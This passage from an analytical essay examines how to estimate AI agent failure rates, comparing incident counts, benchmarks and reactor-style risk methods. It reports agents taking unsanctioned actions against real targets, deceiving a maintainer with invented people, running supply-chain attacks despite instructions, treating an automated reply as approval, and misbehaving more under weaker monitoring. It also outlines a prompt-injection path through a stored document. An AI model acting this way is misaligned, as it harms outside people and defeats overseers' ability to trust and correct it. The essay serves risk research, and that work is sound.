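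METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records because they were too long for people to read, so its count of participants depends partly on Sol's analysis. Some of the records came from other copies of Sol. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case played down a plainly deceptive act. METR did not catch Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

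### Nineteen actions, ten runs or two models

A smaller incident in the same month allows a more careful count. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge. The models had access to the open internet, and their developers' filters against cyberattacks were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer, who refused.

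AISI gives enough detail to calculate the rate in several ways:

| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, over all runs | 19 in 122 runs | 16 per 100 runs |
| Runs with at least one action | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| Runs of the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Models with at least one such run | 2 of 7 | 29% |

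The 19 actions are the weakest basis for a rate. AISI says they were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. An agent that invents three people to support one plan has made one or perhaps two decisions to deceive, but a researcher could get a higher count by describing the plan in smaller steps. The teams at Ispra likewise got different probabilities because they split up the same failure differently.

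Counting runs is better, but the 8.2% depends on how AISI divided the runs among the seven models. If each model had received the same number of runs and behaved as it did here, the average would have been 3.4%, and neither average describes any one model.

Counting models avoids this, but seven models is a very small sample, and some of the five with no incidents may have had none by chance. Those five averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in one run in ten would have no incidents in nine runs 39% of the time.

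Even the Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online. If the 43 runs were independent, nine failures would give a 95% range of about 11%–35% for the failure rate. With a correlation of only 0.1 between runs, they give as much information as about eight independent runs, and the range widens to 5%–55%.

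It is also unclear what to call the 19 actions. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. But as OpenAI notes in its account of the tests, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible without exceeding its limits. An agent that deceives a stranger under those conditions has done something its employer obviously would not want, but it is harder to identify the rule it broke.

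### One model with several rates

GPT-5.6 Sol has been through enough tests to show how much the rate depends on the definition of failure:

| Test | What counted as a failure | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, reported in July | Trying to cheat by going out of scope or doing something prohibited | 12.6% of tests |
| AISI's runs on the live internet, July | At least one unsanctioned action against real targets | 2.9% of runs |
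| AISI's simulation, September | A completed attack on software outside the test | 6.3% of runs |
| OpenAI's simulation | A serious flag for misbehaviour | About 0.13 per 100 tasks |

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the first figure and says that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. The last figure uses counts from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which reports 73 serious flags for Sol, and assumes that Sol did the same 54,218 tasks as its successor. The highest rate in the table is almost a hundred times the lowest, but all four could be accurate because they describe different acts in different situations.

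AISI's September test compared Sol with that successor, GPT-6 Astra, before OpenAI released it. The institute simulated the internet and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. An analyst who predicted Astra's rate from Sol's would have been too low by a factor of almost five, and one who relied on GPT-5.5's record might have left the attack out of the study.

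OpenAI's test results changed in the opposite direction. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, and OpenAI considers Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in realistic office work. So one model's failure rate does not apply to the next, and whether the new model is better or worse depends on the situation. Astra may well be safer than Sol with a company's files but more dangerous in a difficult hacking exercise.

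Some of the increase in AISI's test may come from skill. An attack counted only if the agent completed it, so an agent that was willing to attack but not skilled enough to finish would have looked safe. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that Astra broke through a simulated company network in all 11 of its completed runs, while Sol never did. The agents were supposed to break into that network, so the result measures only ability. The rates of 29.2% and 6.3% in AISI's test reflect both ability and propensity, though a measure of propensity should exclude ability.

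Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of these runs are less clear violations than the percentage suggests, although a person who did the same would be looking for an excuse. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

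### What copies take away

Human error probabilities are averages over people who differ, as the Halden crews did, and in a large workforce such an average is fairly stable. If each of 1,200 employees independently had a 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would be expected to join, and the number would usually fall between 5 and 19. If 1,200 copies of a model all make the same decision, with a 1% chance that they join, the expected number is also 12, but the actual number is always either 0 or 1,200.

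Variety also makes it more likely that somebody objects. If each of 700 people in a conspiracy had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reported it would be less than one in a thousand. None of the 700 agents reported the attack. Some wrote that they had no way to reach a human, so a reporting channel might have changed this. In experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, an approved way to report being stuck reduced shortcuts. The channel would have to work for the model in general, though, because any one copy was unlikely to be unusually conscientious.

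A human workforce also changes slowly, so a plant that replaces a tenth of its operators each year can expect most of last year's error rates to hold. A company that moves from Sol to Astra can replace all its agents in one day, and the error rates it measured for Sol may then no longer apply.

### What copies make possible

Having many copies of one model also makes its failure rate easier to estimate. A developer can test the model 5,000 times before anyone relies on it. If the tests are independent and show no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.06%, and that limit applies to every copy that faces the same conditions. Nobody can test a human operator that many times, and the results would be weak evidence about the operator on the next shift.

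Corrections spread just as quickly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers. When Seabrook's operators falsified their rounds, the company had to investigate and discipline people one at a time, and it could not quickly improve the rest of the staff's attitudes.

But the number of tests can be misleading for the same reason as the number of agents. Suppose the 5,000 tests are ten scenarios run 500 times each, and runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is then about 20. With 5,000 different scenarios run once each, it could be close to 5,000, if the scenarios are not all variations on a few ideas. A developer with a fixed number of runs should therefore usually use them to test new situations rather than repeat old ones.

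Tests of single agents would also have missed much of what happened in July. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks by volunteering for experiments. To estimate how often groups attack somebody, a developer has to run whole groups and count each as one trial. The developer would need about 300 groups without an attack to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one group in a hundred attacks somebody. In groups of 1,200, that is 360,000 agents. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to study one such group. Smaller groups and simpler checks would cost much less, but a group of 20 might never behave like a group of 1,200.

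Once a developer retrains a model to stop it from attacking outside systems, the earlier failure rate no longer applies, and neither do the reassuring results from other tests. The developer can rerun all of those tests on the new model, which no plant could do with a new crew. But as AISI acknowledges, tests based on past incidents do not find failures that no earlier model has shown.

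## Proposals to carry reliability figures over to AI

Each test in the previous section gives a failure rate for one kind of situation, but a company deciding whether to release an agent needs an estimate that covers many. Several groups have tried to get one by borrowing methods from reactor safety. Mishra and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to apply human reliability analysis and failure rates to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reworked PRA so that an assessor could use it on a whole AI system.

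Two proposals from 2026 are narrower. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how consistently agents perform. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, estimates how often a person and an AI would both miss the same hazard. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop of 22 experts to list what such estimates still lack, and compare two existing ways of making them.

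| Proposal | What it estimates | Data | Treatment of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | The chance of harm of a given size within a set period | Tests, incidents and expert judgement | Groups an agent's deliberate acts with other harm done competently |
| Rabanser and colleagues | How consistent, robust, predictable and safe an agent is | Repeated runs of two benchmarks | Counts broken rules whatever the reason |
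| Radpour | The chance that a person and an AI both miss a hazard | Assumed accuracy figures | Assumes honest oversights |
| The two approaches that Jackson and colleagues compare | Yearly damage, or the chance of crossing a risk threshold | Past attacks, benchmark scores and expert judgement | Mainly models human attackers |

### From a feature of the system to a band of likelihood

Under the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors go through the features of an AI system one at a time, such as its planning ability or its access to the internet. They ask what harm would become possible if that feature were as strong as it could plausibly get and everything else stayed the same. Then they trace a path from the feature to the harm. One example concerns an assistant with a library of reference documents:

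1. The assistant can add outside documents to its library.
2. An attacker writes a document that contains hidden instructions.
3. The assistant stores the document.
4. The instructions resurface when a user asks a routine question.
5. The assistant sends private data to someone who should not have it.
6. People lose their privacy.

The assessors estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiply. In simplified form:

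P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

Some of these probabilities can come from tests. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to succeed at that step. Most of the others come from expert judgement.

The result goes into one of nine likelihood bands. Eight of them each span a factor of ten, from 1 in 10 or more likely down to 1 in 100 million. The ninth is for anything rarer than 1 in a trillion, so no band covers probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

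Broad bands are sensible when nobody knows the exact figure, but the uncertainty grows as the path gets longer. If three steps each have a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, their product is between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range covers three bands, and the assessors must pick one. Under the method, a team that cannot agree uses the highest estimate that remains after discussion.

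The bands come with everyday examples to help assessors judge them, and several of the examples are wrong. Rolling a double six three times in a row has a probability of 1 in 46,656, but it appears in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The bands for a straight flush and four of a kind in poker are swapped. These mistakes are easy to fix, and the accompanying workbook is an early version. Still, they illustrate how bad people are at telling one low probability from another, a difficulty that Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge.

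A table then combines the likelihood with one of six severity levels to give a risk level from 0 to 9. For the worst outcomes, such as 500 million deaths, the likelihood has little effect. Raising it a thousandfold, from the band that starts at 1 in 100 million to the one that starts at 1 in 100,000, raises the risk level only from 6 to 7. An assessor whose estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand will therefore still rank the scenario near the top, but the table also barely distinguishes between catastrophic scenarios whose likelihoods differ by that much.

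The method comes closest to addressing intent when it distinguishes harm from competence, "succeeding at something we don't want", from harm from incompetence. Harm from competence includes both the agent that booked a forbidden flight to Tokyo and a system that helps a criminal plan a fraud, although in the fraud a person made the choice. An analyst would need propensity tests for the flight but crime records for the fraud. The method can include a measured propensity as one step in a path, but it has no procedure of its own for estimating one.

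### Running the same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks in which they could issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and made some of the tools fail.

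They calculate twelve scores. The one for consistent outcomes uses the share of runs, p, in which the agent succeeds at a task:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

This gives 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Averaged over all the tasks, it can answer for agents the question that the Halden study left open for crews. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs overall scores 0 if every task is a coin toss, and 1 if it always manages half the tasks and never manages the others. (With only five runs per task, a coin toss would actually score about 0.2 on average.)

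Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, and barely at all on the web and file tasks, although the newest models broke fewer rules. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The safety score covers broken rules:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

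A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one a severity of 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of its tasks therefore gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, and they leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters.

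An AI model decides whether the agent broke a rule based on what the agent did, not why. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of precise arithmetic. A refund that the agent knew it was not allowed to give would count as the same kind of violation. The safety score therefore combines human error probability and propensity in unknown proportions.

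The other scores have different problems with deliberate failures. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut every time is perfectly consistent. The predictability scores depend on asking the agent how confident it is that it did the job properly, and an agent that failed on purpose could lie, just as Seabrook's operators could if asked whether they had done their rounds. These problems are not flaws in a study of honest errors. Rabanser and colleagues exclude value alignment from their scope and warn that a reliable agent can still pursue goals its user does not want.

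### When a person and an AI both miss a hazard

Radpour was responding to a benchmark whose developers judged current models unsafe for laboratory work, because the models could not identify more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that the AI would not be working alone. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 60%, the chance that both miss one is:

0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

An AI that misses two hazards in five would thus cut the laboratory's misses from 20% to 8%. But the multiplication is correct only if the two miss hazards independently. THERP's dependence formulas give quite different results, and they also depend on who checks whom:

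| Dependence | Both miss, if the AI checks the researcher | Both miss, if the researcher checks the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Low | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| Moderate | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| High | 14.0% | 24.0% |
| Complete | 20.0% | 40.0% |

With moderate dependence the figure is 9.7% or 12.6%, well below 20%, so the argument for adding an imperfect AI still holds. It fails in the last two rows of the right-hand column, where the laboratory misses more hazards than the researcher would have missed alone. This can happen if the researcher looks less carefully when the AI has raised no alarm. In the bottom row, the researcher has stopped looking and accepts the AI's list.

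Radpour calls correlated errors the "most dangerous regime" and gives uncritical deference to the AI as an example. The paper then states, without measuring it, that an AI used as an adviser or auditor makes errors that are "largely uncorrelated" with lapses of human attention. It argues that a language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision. That is a good reason to expect independent errors on a night shift, but a weaker one when a hazard is missing from the textbooks that both the human and the model learned from.

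Radpour notes that the researcher also has to act on the AI's warnings. If the two miss hazards independently but the researcher ignores half of the AI's correct warnings, the laboratory still misses 14% of hazards (0.2 × 0.7). Measuring the combined rate directly is safer because the result includes the effects of any dependence and ignored warnings. Radpour cites a clinical study that did this and found that AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

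All of these figures assume that both parties are trying to find the hazard. With an agent that breaks rules, the roles are usually reversed, and the AI does the work while a person checks it. A supervisor who catches 80% of an agent's honest errors may catch almost none of the violations it hides, just as reading Seabrook's forms did not reveal the skipped rounds.

### Why reactor methods fit AI poorly

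An analyst can list most of the ways a pump might fail before it does. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not possible for general-purpose AI, which people use for an open-ended range of tasks. Its mistakes can look like correct work, and nobody can read its decision rules the way an engineer reads a circuit diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can discover new ways to fail, and compare anticipating its failures to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

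Jackson and colleagues compare two approaches that deal with only part of this. One takes a scenario, such as a type of cyberattack, and multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage. Experts then estimate how much AI raises each figure. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to estimate whether the risk has crossed a threshold. Jackson and colleagues mainly discuss people misusing AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and cover only some of the ways an AI system itself might escape control.

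Dependence is a problem here too, because most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For instance, a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Estimating all these correlations could add more uncertainty than it removes.

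Data is also scarce. Benchmarks can show whether a system has an ability, but not how often anyone will use it. Incident records often leave out what the AI contributed. Experts have to fill the gaps, and because there are few suitable experts, some researchers ask language models instead. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is circular, since the estimates then come from the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated.

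Nobody can check the final figures against catastrophes that have not happened. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest checking parts of a risk model, for example by measuring in a trial how much an AI helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the experts' estimate for that step. The experiments on agents under pressure could likewise be used to check estimates of the chance that an agent breaks a rule in a given situation.

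### How developers state the risk

Developers tend to state these risks in words rather than numbers. Many have published frameworks that define which capabilities would require them to add safeguards or pause, and Jackson and colleagues find the definitions largely qualitative. One common phrase, "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, has no number attached. California's law on frontier AI specifies the size of the harm (more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but not how likely that harm has to be.

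The evidence behind such statements often concerns what a system can do. In a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, a developer may argue that the system lacks an ability it would need to cause the harm. This argument is attractive because it holds whatever the system's intentions are. But Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a system may have an ability that testers fail to bring out. An argument that holds for one model can also fail for the next, as it would have between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in AISI's supply-chain test.

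Once a system is able to take a misaligned action, its developer has to show that it would not do so. OpenAI has relevant counts from its own simulation, in which Astra received about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. On the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, that rate is three bands below the 29.2% from AISI's test. If a system card only called Astra's risk of misaligned action "low", readers could not tell whether the word referred to OpenAI's simulation or AISI's test.

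Wisakanto and colleagues also criticise developers for relying mostly on their own evaluations, with too little outside oversight. A reliability figure would not solve that problem, although an outsider can at least try to reproduce a count of flags.

### Whether a number helps

Much of the case for structured estimates is that they expose hidden disagreement. Two people can agree that a risk is low, then write down probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors record their evidence and assumptions for every scenario, and say what would change the result. They argue that a rough order of magnitude reached this way is a better basis for decisions than calling a risk "plausible". Jackson and colleagues say that building the model is useful even before anyone fills in the numbers, because it reveals which steps have no evidence behind them.

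The objection to numerical estimates is that readers remember the number and forget the assumptions. Workshop participants worried that detailed models built on poor data give "a false sense of accuracy", and that small changes in weak inputs can overturn the conclusion. The two sides overlap, because Wisakanto also co-wrote the workshop paper. Both papers support numerical estimates while acknowledging that nobody can yet validate them.

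Jackson and colleagues suggest running several different models and looking for agreement. Even if the models give different estimates of the total damage, their results may favor the same safeguard for reducing it. This hope is reasonable, but the Halden teams often got the ranking wrong as well. Models can also produce the same result because they share a mistake, such as the assumption that their inputs are independent.

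For failures that an agent chooses, there is a further difficulty. Suppose that an agent attempts a forbidden act in a share q of its tasks. One monitor misses 10% of the attempts and another misses 30%:

- First monitor: 0.1 × q
- Second monitor: 0.3 × q

If the agent behaves the same way under both monitors, the first is three times better whatever q is, and the developer does not need to estimate q. But in SchemeArena, several models misbehaved more when researchers monitored only their actions. If the agent made three times as many attempts under the first monitor, that monitor's advantage would disappear. The developer would have to test the agent with each monitor in place, and the agent might recognise the tests.

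The developer needs q itself to decide whether to release the agent. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any value from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 300. If the developer publishes only that figure, readers can't tell that it could be wrong by a factor of about 30 in either direction. Publishing the whole range would be more honest, though it may be too wide to settle whether the release is safe.
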